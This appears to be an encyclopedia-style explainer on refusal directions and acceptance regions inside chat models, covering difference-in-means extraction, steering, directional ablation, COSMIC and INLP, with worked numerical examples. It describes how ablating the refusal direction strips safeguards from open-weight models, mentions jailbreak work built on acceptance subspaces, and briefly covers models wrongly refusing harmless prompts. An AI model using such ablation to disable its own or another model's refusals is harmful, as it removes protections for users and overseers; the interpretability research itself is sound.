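# Refusal and Acceptance Subspaces in Large Language Models

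## What do "direction", "subspace" and "refusal" mean inside a language model?

A refusal subspace is a set of directions in a language model's internal state that represents or controls its choice to decline a request. Chat models, which are language models trained for conversation, answer most questions and decline some. The choice depends on long lists of numbers that the model computes before it writes a word, and researchers have searched those numbers for differences between refused and accepted requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that was enough to switch refusal on or off. Much of the work since then has examined whether one direction fully accounts for refusal. Related work maps the acceptance region, the set of internal states from which the model goes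 on to answer.

The study of refusal and acceptance subspaces is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its parts. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models with public weights, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

### One request, from template to first word

One request that Arditi and colleagues used is "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health." Before the model receives it, software wraps it in a chat template, which places markers before and after the request to open and close the user's turn. Most templates end with another marker that opens the assistant's turn. The software then splits the whole string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

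Post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the request and the reply. They are the same for every request, so if activations at these positions differ between two requests, the difference must come from how the model processed the preceding text. The model also produces the first word of its reply from the last of these positions, so they are a natural place to look for a decision.

Each token starts out as a vector, its embedding, and then passes through the model's layers. Leaving out some technical details, layer $l$ does this at token position $i$:

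$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the current position and earlier ones, which is how a closing marker can hold information about yoga. The MLP part, a small network of neurons, works on one position at a time. Both parts *add* their output to what was there before. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It equals the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. The stream's value at a given layer and token position is an activation. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

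After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model selects a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. The reply to the yoga request began with "Sure". Refusals from Gemma, Google's open model, generally begin with "I", as in "I cannot".

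### Directions, subspaces, cones and regions

An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. The individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look at directions instead.

A direction is a vector of length one, written $\hat{r}$. The projection of an activation $x$ onto it is the number $\hat{r}^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ extends along $\hat{r}$. For example, in three dimensions, let $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $x = (2, 1, 2)$. The projection is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Dividing this by the length of $x$, which is 3, gives the cosine similarity, 2/3. Cosine similarity depends only on where two vectors point. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they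 are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point opposite ways.

In high dimensions, unlike in three, two random vectors are almost always close to orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.5 means two directions are strongly similar.

A subspace is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling and adding some chosen vectors. Suppose the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero, is at the centre of a room. An infinite straight line through the centre is a one-dimensional subspace, and an infinite flat sheet through the centre is a two-dimensional one. A subspace always contains the origin, and if it contains a vector, it also contains every multiple of that vector, including its negative.

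A cone is what remains of a subspace when the scaling factors may not go below zero. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, use the idea for refusal. With basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other, their cone is

$$\left\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

without the origin itself. Two basis vectors give a quarter of a sheet, and three give one of the eight corners into which the room divides. The restriction has a purpose, since a vector that strengthens refusal would be expected to weaken it when reversed. On paper the cone goes on forever. In practice the model breaks down if one adds too long a vector.

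A region is any set of points, such as everything on one side of a plane or inside a ball. It need not contain the origin or extend without limit. The activations from which a model answers form a region. If they formed a subspace, then doubling, reversing or zeroing an accepted activation would always give another accepted one, and there is no reason to expect that. Some papers write "acceptance subspace" anyway. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) also uses "subspace" loosely. It splits a model's representations into a "concept subspace" and the part at right angles to it, but notes in a footnote that the concept subspace is not strictly a linear subspace.

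### Do directions mean anything?

The geometry above holds for any vectors. The linear representation hypothesis is the further, empirical conjecture that networks represent features, such as a topic or a sentiment, as directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction. The further an activation projects along this direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as being about the bridge.

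It is unclear how far the linear representation hypothesis holds, partly because people mean different things by it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, since language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the features that aren't directions. Most papers that invoke the hypothesis assume it to justify a linear method.

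Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim of linear structure for one feature, model, layer and dataset at a time. They retell a case that shows why the choice of feature matters. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout told white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the experimenters used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, so the information was linear but the colour labels had missed it. The formal arguments for linear structure also cover only the last layer, while the clearest results tend to come from middle layers. In one 28-layer model, reading and steering a set of behaviours that included refusal worked best at layer 15.

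For refusal, the hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption, because subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a vector whether or not the model uses it.

### Reading a signal and showing that it acts

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless". A linear probe with two labels is defined by a direction and a cut-off point along it. Clustering is a looser test of whether the activations of refused and accepted requests fall into separate groups. Success with either method shows that the activations contain information about the distinction, but not that the model uses it. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and wording, particularly when they come from different datasets, and a probe can rely on those differences instead.

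Lee and colleagues call these two claims the formation and the use of a representation, and testing a claim about use requires an intervention. Activation addition, also called steering, tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha\hat{r}$. Directional ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction by removing whatever lies along it, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$. In the example above, ablation turns $(2, 1, 2)$ into $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$, whose projection on $\hat{r}$ is zero, and leaves everything at right angles to $\hat{r}$ unchanged. Adding $3\hat{r}$ instead raises the projection from 2 to 5. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction to Gemma 7B's activations, the model declined the yoga request, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

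Interventions can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that is inactive in normal operation, so the result revealed nothing about how the model ordinarily reaches that answer. Conversely, ablating a direction that a model does use may change nothing if the model has a backup route. Any claim about normal operation therefore needs evidence beyond the intervention itself.

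Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not need a label in advance. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a long list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds it as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where each column of $D$ is a direction from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to rebuild $h$ accurately with few active coefficients. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and people interpret it by looking at which texts activate it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, used SAEs with 16,384 latents per layer to decompose refusal directions. In an SAE, one concept may be spread over several latents, or a specialised latent may absorb a broader one, so an inactive latent does not prove that the concept is absent. The original motive for SAEs, the view that networks pack unrelated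 concepts into the same neurons, is now disputed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### Where refusal comes from

Models learn to refuse mostly in the last of the three training stages described in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). A model is first pre-trained on a very large body of text. Instruction fine-tuning then teaches it to do what a user asks, and safety fine-tuning teaches it to decline some of those requests.

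In the simplest form, supervised training, the developer supplies requests $x$ with a preferred reply $y^p$, which for a harmful request is a refusal, and trains the model to lower its prediction error $\ell(f_\theta(x), y^p)$. Preference training uses pairs of replies, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to score replies from such comparisons, and the developer then trains the chat model to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the model after instruction fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues also study unlearning, which pushes the model away from the worse reply by subtracting a multiple of the error on that reply from the supervised objective. Among the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues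 study, the Qwen and Yi models had supervised training, and the Gemma and Llama models had preference training.

### How researchers score a refusal

Every claim that a direction controls refusal rests on a count of refusals, and counting them is harder than it sounds.

The refusal score that takes the least compute can be calculated without generating a full reply. Arditi and colleagues list the tokens with which a given model tends to begin its refusals, add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them as the first token of its reply, and take the log-odds of the sum $P$, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. This is fast enough to screen hundreds of candidate directions, but it ignores everything after the first token.

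The traditional way to detect refusal in full replies is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use twelve, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. They describe two replies where this fails. One opened with a refusal phrase but then gave the harmful content. The other responded to a demand for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round, without using a stock phrase. They therefore added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that judges whether a reply is safe. Phrase matching also doesn't check whether a reply is coherent, which is a weakness in steering experiments because steering too strongly can make the model produce incoherent text.

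The bigger weakness of phrase lists is that they miss indirect refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals. Classifier models detect refusals better, and so does a language model given written instructions. Joad and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open classifier, on replies to XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared seven detectors on a larger set of XSTest replies, and GuardReasoner-8B performed best.

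| Detector | Replies | Agreement with human label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 stock phrases | 200, from 32 models | 77.5% | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | the same 200 | 90.0% | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* |
| Stock phrases | 401 from XSTest | 90.0% | Joad and colleagues |
| WildGuard | the same 401 | 96.3% | Joad and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 2,250 from XSTest | 95.1% | *Which Words a Model Fears* |

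The figures from Joad and colleagues somewhat overstate both methods' agreement with human labels, because they leave out the 49 replies (of 450) on which the human annotators disagreed. When those replies are included and labelled by majority vote, WildGuard's agreement falls to 89.5%. The disputed replies ask for clarification, or state a limitation and then partly help.

Human annotators also find partial refusals hard to label consistently. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 95.8% of 500 replies, but agreement was 97% on refusals and only 49% on partial refusals. The overall figure is high because most of the sample consisted of plain refusals. Agreement can also vary by language. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers reviewed an automatic judge, and agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa,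 which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was only 0.56 for Telugu, where four prompts caused most of the disagreements, compared with 0.85 to 0.91 for the other Indian languages in the study.

Some of the disagreement is about what "refusal" should mean. *Which Words a Model Fears* counts only an explicit statement that the assistant cannot, will not or may not do the task, even if the content then follows. A reply that quietly changes the subject does not count. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts deflections without substance as refusals, along with on-topic answers that leave out the harmful specifics. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) had annotators judge whether the assistant declines the central request, openly or implicitly. Each rule is defensible, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. If an intervention turns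 blunt refusals into polite evasions, a count of refusal phrases will show that refusal has disappeared, while under the rules of *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* almost nothing has changed.

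## How is a refusal direction found and tested?

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by averaging a model's activations over requests it should refuse, averaging them again over requests it should answer, and subtracting one average from the other. This method is called difference-in-means, and Arditi and colleagues built their 2024 study on it. It gives a separate vector for every layer and token position. Some of these vectors control refusal far better than others, so most of the work is choosing one and then testing it on requests that weren't used to choose it.

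### From prompts to candidate directions

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts. The harmful ones came from published safety test sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They ran each prompt through the model in its chat template and recorded the activation at every layer for each template token after the instruction.

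Write $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ for the activation that prompt $t$ produces at layer $l$ and position $i$. The two averages and their difference are

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Suppose a model had a residual stream of only three dimensions, with a harmful mean of $(4, 1, 2)$ and a harmless mean of $(1, 1, -2)$. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives $r = (3, 0, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, $\sqrt{9 + 0 + 16} = 5$, gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The second coordinate is 0 because both groups average 1 there, even if it varies a lot from prompt to prompt. The harmful mean projects to 4 along $\hat{r}$ and the harmless mean to −1, so the gap between the two means equals the length of $r$.

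A model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens yields 160 such vectors. Computing them takes little data. In an earlier write-up, Arditi and colleagues used 512 prompts of each kind and noted that 32 also worked well. Using more prompts averages out random variation, but it does not remove a systematic difference between the two sets that is unrelated to refusal.

### Choosing one candidate

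Arditi and colleagues chose the refusal direction using activation addition and directional ablation, which they applied in different places. They added the vector at its full length, $x' = x + r$, at every token position but only at the layer it came from. They ablated the direction, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$, at every token position and every layer, after both the attention part and the MLP, because later layers could otherwise write it back into the residual stream.

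In the three-dimensional model, the projection of the activation $(2, 5, 1)$ onto $\hat{r}$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. Ablation subtracts $2.0 \times (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.2, 0, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, 5, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero. The middle coordinate stays at 5. Activation addition would give $(5, 5, 5)$, with a projection of 7.

Arditi and colleagues then tested every candidate on 32 validation prompts per class. They ablated it on the harmful prompts and measured the refusal score, the log-odds that the reply opens with one of the model's usual refusal tokens. Among the candidates that met certain conditions, they chose the one with the lowest average score. Adding the candidate to the model's activations on harmless prompts had to raise the average log-odds above zero, making a refusal opening more likely than not. Ablating it on harmless prompts had to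 leave the model's next-token probabilities nearly unchanged, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence below 0.1. The KL divergence between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$, which is zero when they are identical. If a model gave "Sure" a probability of 80% and "Here" 20%, and the ablation changed these to 60% and 40%, the divergence would be about 0.09, just under the limit.

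They also discarded every candidate from the last fifth of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may represent a particular word, such as the "I" in "I cannot". Ablating that direction would stop the model from starting with "I", and this would count as a success on the first-token score even if the model then refused in other words.

### Results on 13 models

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. To test whether refusal depends on the direction, Arditi and colleagues ablated it while each model processed 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which were separate from the training prompts. Refusal rates fell sharply, and the safety classifier judged many more replies unsafe, so the models had not merely stopped using stock refusal phrases. To test whether the direction is enough to produce refusal,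 they added it while the models processed 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse these requests. The results also showed that safeguards in open-weight models are easy to remove.

The test prompts were new, so picking the best of many candidates cannot explain the result. The experiment did not show whether the selected direction was the only one that would have passed, and researchers have since found others by gradient-based search. Because the direction was ablated at every layer, the experiment also provides little evidence about where in the network it matters.

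Ablation did not make the models noticeably less capable. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU (school and professional knowledge), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) moved by at most 1.5 percentage points, sometimes upwards. The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite a popular falsehood. Accuracy on it fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of its categories, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to the topics that models refuse. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the direction has some effect on answers to harmless questions.

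### What else the contrast picks up

Difference-in-means captures every average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, including differences in topic. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) drew its prompts from the same collections as Arditi and colleagues. One of its harmful prompts asks for a fake bank website that steals login details, while a harmless one asks for three animals with hollow bones. Crime, computers and the internet will all be more common in the harmful prompts, so the vector may partly represent these topics too.

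Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, measured how much harm this does. They built pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the part that should trigger a refusal. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to…" might end with picking the lock on a front door in one version and drafting a weekly meal plan in the other. They built similar pairs for ambiguous questions and for questions about something that does not exist, such as an invented novel. For each of these three reasons not to answer, they computed one direction from 64 matched pairs and another from prompts with separate sources, and then steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with both.

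Itai and colleagues found that the matched directions had larger effects for all three reasons, whether added or subtracted. Every vector in their main comparison had a length of 16, so a vector that also contained a topic part had a smaller refusal part. For example, if the two parts are equal in size and at right angles, the refusal part is only about 71% as long as the whole vector, and the topic part pushes the activation in an irrelevant direction.

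This result calls for caution because the 128 test pairs for each refusal reason were matched pairs built the same way as those used to find the matched directions, which gave those directions an advantage. Matching also reduces the difference in topic without removing it, since one prompt in a pair can be about a lock and the other about a meal plan. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that for harmful requests, unlike ambiguous ones, the content itself has to change. The model also refused every harmful test prompt before any steering, so adding the direction could show an effect only on the harmless prompts.

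Itai and colleagues also steered with random vectors and found no effect. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size makes a model refuse, but the refusal direction could still be a topic direction. In the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B, a random vector of length 16 typically extends only about 0.3 along any given direction, so it hardly tests the effect of any particular one. A more demanding control would be the difference in means between two sets of *harmless* prompts on different topics.

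Researchers can also sort prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the mean activation on prompts that a model did not refuse from the mean on prompts that it refused, drawing both groups from the safety dataset BeaverTails. Using one dataset avoids the mismatch between collections, and sorting by response places a harmless prompt that the model wrongly refuses in the refused group. Refused prompts still tend to be more harmful, though, so the vector can mix the model's decision to refuse with its assessment of harm. Researchers have since extracted a separate harmfulness direction to distinguish the two.

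Even when the prompts, layer and position are fixed, the direction found depends on the extraction method. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares questions a small model refused with questions it answered wrongly. At the same layer, the difference in means and the direction of a trained probe had a cosine similarity of 0.46. That is far above the 0.02 expected by chance in 2,048 dimensions, but well below 1, the value for identical directions.

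The two methods optimise different things. Difference-in-means connects the centres of the two groups, however spread out the groups are. A probe tries to sort individual items, so it gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a group. The probe direction in this study was close to

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} r$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction. Return to $r = (3, 0, 4)$ and suppose that activations within each group have a standard deviation of 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the others. Dividing by the variances gives $w \propto (0.33, 0, 4)$. The first coordinate has almost vanished because it is too noisy to sort by, and the cosine between $w$ and $r$ is 0.85. In the small model, 96% of the length of the mean difference lay in the plane where activations varied most, against 47%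 for the probe direction. Wide variation within a group is what one would expect from topic and wording, so the mean difference may have absorbed more of both. That does not make the probe direction the better one for steering, since a direction that sorts activations well need not be one that the rest of the network responds to.

The choice of layer and token position can also distort results. The best position varies by model, even among the post-instruction tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the last token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama 3.1 8B. Itai and colleagues found that steering in early layers often made the model repeat tokens or break down in other ways, and that the useful effects were concentrated in the middle layers. A weak result at an early layer may therefore show only that the intervention damaged the model.

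### Choosing without refusal phrases

To select a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues' method needs a list of the tokens that begin a model's refusals. The selection score would be unreliable for a model that begins refusals in an unusual way or begins ordinary answers with "I". COSMIC, a method by Siu and colleagues, also uses difference-in-means but selects among the candidate directions by comparing activations.

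It begins by finding the 10% of layers where the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. For each candidate, it then collects activations at those layers in four conditions: harmless prompts as they are ($\bar{a}$), harmless prompts with the candidate added ($\bar{a}_+$), harmful prompts as they are ($\bar{b}$), and harmful prompts with the candidate ablated ($\bar{b}_-$). The bars stand for averages over prompts. The chosen candidate is the one with the highest value of

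$$\cos(\bar{a}_+, \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{a}, \bar{b}_-)$$

Adding a good refusal direction should make the rest of the network process harmless requests as harmful, and ablating it should make the network process harmful requests as harmless.

In the three-dimensional model, the harmless mean $(1, 1, -2)$ and the harmful mean $(4, 1, 2)$ have a cosine of only 0.09. Adding $r$ to the harmless mean gives exactly the harmful mean, so the first term of the score is 1. Ablating $\hat{r}$ from the harmful mean gives $(1.6, 1, -1.2)$, whose cosine with the harmless mean is 0.91. But the first term would be 1 for any two sets of prompts, even recipes and gardening tips, if it were measured where $r$ was computed. The score is informative because it measures whether the change carries over to other parts of the network, though only the choice of prompts ties it to refusal. Siu and colleagues found that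 some candidates scored well on activations but still failed to change refusals, so they added filters, including the same KL limit and the same ban on the last fifth of the layers.

The COSMIC paper compared its selection rule with the earlier one based on refusal tokens, using eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Both rules selected a direction in seven of the models, and the layers they chose were at most one apart. The token position matched in four of the seven. COSMIC's directions generally steered the models about as well as those chosen by refusal tokens, though occasionally worse. Relying on stock refusal phrases therefore probably did not distort the earlier selections much, at least in models that refuse in the usual way.

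For the eighth model, Gemma 2 27B, no candidate met the conditions of the token-based rule, and COSMIC picked a vector from layer 0 that hardly ever induced a refusal. Layer 0 holds the embeddings, and a template token has the same embedding in every request, so a difference in means there cannot contain any information about harm. The model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts were also unusually similar at every layer, which Siu and colleagues suggest makes a good direction hard to extract.

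The case for COSMIC is stronger when a model's output doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Siu and colleagues instructed six models to answer every request, even a question about the primary colours, with "I can't fulfill that request." The instruction was present while COSMIC chose among candidate directions and, in one of two versions, also while they computed the candidates. They then removed the instruction and added the chosen direction on 512 harmless requests. The table gives the share of those requests that each model refused.

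| Model | No instruction | Instruction during selection | Instruction during extraction and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 76% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69% | 63% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2% | 3% | 6% |

When the models were instructed to repeat a sentence, selection mostly still worked, but extraction often failed, and in Qwen2.5 72B the direction lost almost all of its effect. That makes sense if the usual contrast depends partly on the model preparing two different replies, because the instruction makes the replies the same and leaves only the requests different. Siu and colleagues also present COSMIC as a way to tell genuine refusals from deceptive ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models were following an instruction and the researchers already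 knew which prompts were harmful. The refusal rates in the table also come from matching stock phrases, a method that the selection step avoids.

### Absence and opposite

Ablation sets the projection on $\hat{r}$ to zero, but zero need not be where harmless requests sit. In the three-dimensional model their mean is at −1. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose proposed a correction in 2024 called affine concept editing, which Siu and colleagues also tested. It ablates the direction, puts back the harmless average, and then adds a chosen multiple of $r$:

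$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x + \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top \nu + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the activation $(2, 5, 1)$ becomes $(0.2, 5, -1.4)$, which has the harmless projection of −1. With $\alpha = 1$, it becomes $(3.2, 5, 2.6)$, which has the harmful projection of 4.

Plain ablation suppressed refusal better than the affine version in the largest Llama and Qwen models, while the affine version did better in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 27B, the affine version induced refusal on 76% of harmless requests, but COSMIC had also chosen a vector from a much later layer for it, so the affine formula may not be the cause.

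Siu and colleagues then tried the affine version on five models with weakened safeguards. At $\alpha = 1$, it cut harmful answers by 10–20% and caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. Larger values had erratic effects, and in a weakened Gemma 2 9B they led to more harmful answers than no steering. If refusal simply increased with the projection on one direction, more steering would never reduce it. Siu and colleagues conclude that either refusal has a more complicated shape in these models or difference-in-means found the wrong vector. Another possibility is that a long enough vector moves the activation outside the range in which the model works normally.

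Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, approach the question with another method of extraction. They compare activation addition and directional ablation, both based on difference-in-means, with two interventions derived from iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out* (2020) as a way to strip attributes such as gender from a model's representations. It trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, removes the classifier's direction $\hat{w}_1$ from all the activations, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until the classifiers do no better than chance. After $k$ rounds the activations have lost $k$ directions, all at right angles to each other:

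$$x' = x - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat{w}_j \hat{w}_j^\top x$$

$k$ depends on which directions the classifiers pick, so it does not measure how many dimensions refusal occupies. Suppose the first classifier in the three-dimensional model relies on the first coordinate alone. Removing that coordinate leaves means of $(0, 1, 2)$ and $(0, 1, -2)$, which still differ, so INLP needs another round. Ablating $\hat{r}$ instead moves both means to the same point, $(1.6, 1, -1.2)$. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that once the means of two groups coincide, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations. Removing one direction is therefore always enough to remove the information a linear classifier can use, but only for the layer, position and prompts that supplied the means. A large $k$ may just mean that the classifiers kept picking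 directions other than the one between the means.

Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model might encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite, but leave the question for future work. For refusal, the absence would be an activation with no component along the refusal direction, which is what directional ablation produces. The opposite would be an activation that points towards answering. If a model has a separate representation of a request as fine to answer, ablating refusal will not create it, and researchers would have to look for it in the activations of accepted requests.

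## What counts as an acceptance region?

An acceptance region is the set of activations from which a model goes on to answer. Nobody can write this set down directly, because the outcome depends on everything the later layers do with an activation. Researchers instead use approximations that are easier to compute, such as the cluster of activations from accepted prompts or one side of a probe's boundary. These approximations have different shapes and classify some activations differently, including those that directional ablation produces.

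### Reading acceptance from the first word

The stand-in closest to behaviour is the start of the reply. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses two fixed lists of opening words. The refusal list $\mathcal{R}$ includes "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and the compliance list $\mathcal{C}$ includes "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". Write $P_{\mathcal{R}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ for the total probability that the model gives each list as the first token of its reply. The margin between the lists is

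$$G = \log \frac{P_{\mathcal{R}}}{P_{\mathcal{C}}}$$

If the refusal openers have a total probability of 20% and the compliance openers 60%, then $G = \log(1/3) \approx -1.1$, and the model is more likely to answer than refuse. The acceptance region is then wherever $G$ is negative.

The lists work well for Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that takes audio as well as text. All 300 of its recorded refusals began with "I'm", and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I".

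The same activation at the last token position might lead to an answer after one prompt and a refusal after another, because later layers can also attend to earlier positions. Strictly speaking, an acceptance region is therefore specific to one layer, one position and one surrounding context, though most studies do not address this dependence on context.

### Clusters and the acceptance direction

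Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, define acceptance by comparing groups of prompts. They recorded the final activation at the last token of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts in three Llama chat models and Gemma 7B. They then reduced each activation to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Write $h(x)$ for the activation of prompt $x$, $g$ for the reduction, and $D_a$ and $D_r$ for the harmless and harmful prompts. The acceptance centre $c_a$, the refusal centre $c_r$ and the acceptance direction $e_a$ are

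$$c_a = \frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{x \in D_a} g(h(x)), \qquad c_r = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r} g(h(x)), \qquad e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\lVert c_a - c_r \rVert}$$

The vector $e_a$ is nearly the refusal direction with its sign reversed. PCA subtracts a fixed point from every activation and multiplies the result by a matrix $W^\top$ with two rows, so $c_a - c_r = -W^\top r$, where $r$ is the difference in means at that layer and position. If $r$ lies in the plane that PCA keeps, $e_a$ points in the direction $-\hat{r}$. Otherwise, PCA discards the part of $r$ outside that plane. The names are also slightly misleading, since $D_a$ contains prompts that a model *should* accept, whether or not it did.

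In Llama 2 7B, the two groups formed clearly separate clusters. The first principal component accounted for 46% of the variation in the activations and the second for 4%. In the plane defined by these two components, 86% of the variation was between the groups. Lin and colleagues point out that this separation depends on the prompts. Theirs had similar formats and lengths, which left harmfulness as a main source of variation. With less careful matching, PCA might have picked out question length instead.

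The result was much weaker for Gemma 7B, where only 8% of the variation in the full activation space was between the groups. Lin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the model cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose activations within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 72 directions, and the centres of the groups lie 5 apart along one of them. Only 8% of the variation is then between the groups, yet a cut-off halfway between the centres would sort more than 99% of prompts correctly. Arditi and colleagues also found a direction that controls refusal in Gemma 7B, so the model must process the two kinds of request differently somewhere.

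A cluster becomes a region once someone draws an edge around it. Lin and colleagues draw ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations. For a reduced activation $z$, the ellipse around the harmless cluster is

$$(z - c_a)^\top \Sigma_a^{-1} (z - c_a) \le k^2, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix of that cluster. The ellipse is bounded and need not contain the origin. It describes what is typical of harmless prompts, which is a different matter from what the model will answer. An unusual but innocent request can fall outside, and in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused overlapped with the clusters of prompts it answered. The clusters also change with the token position at which one reads the activations.

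### One side of a boundary

*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) defines an "acceptance subspace" as the activations that do not trigger refusal. In practice, these are activations on the harmless side of a linear probe's boundary or with a negative projection on the refusal direction.

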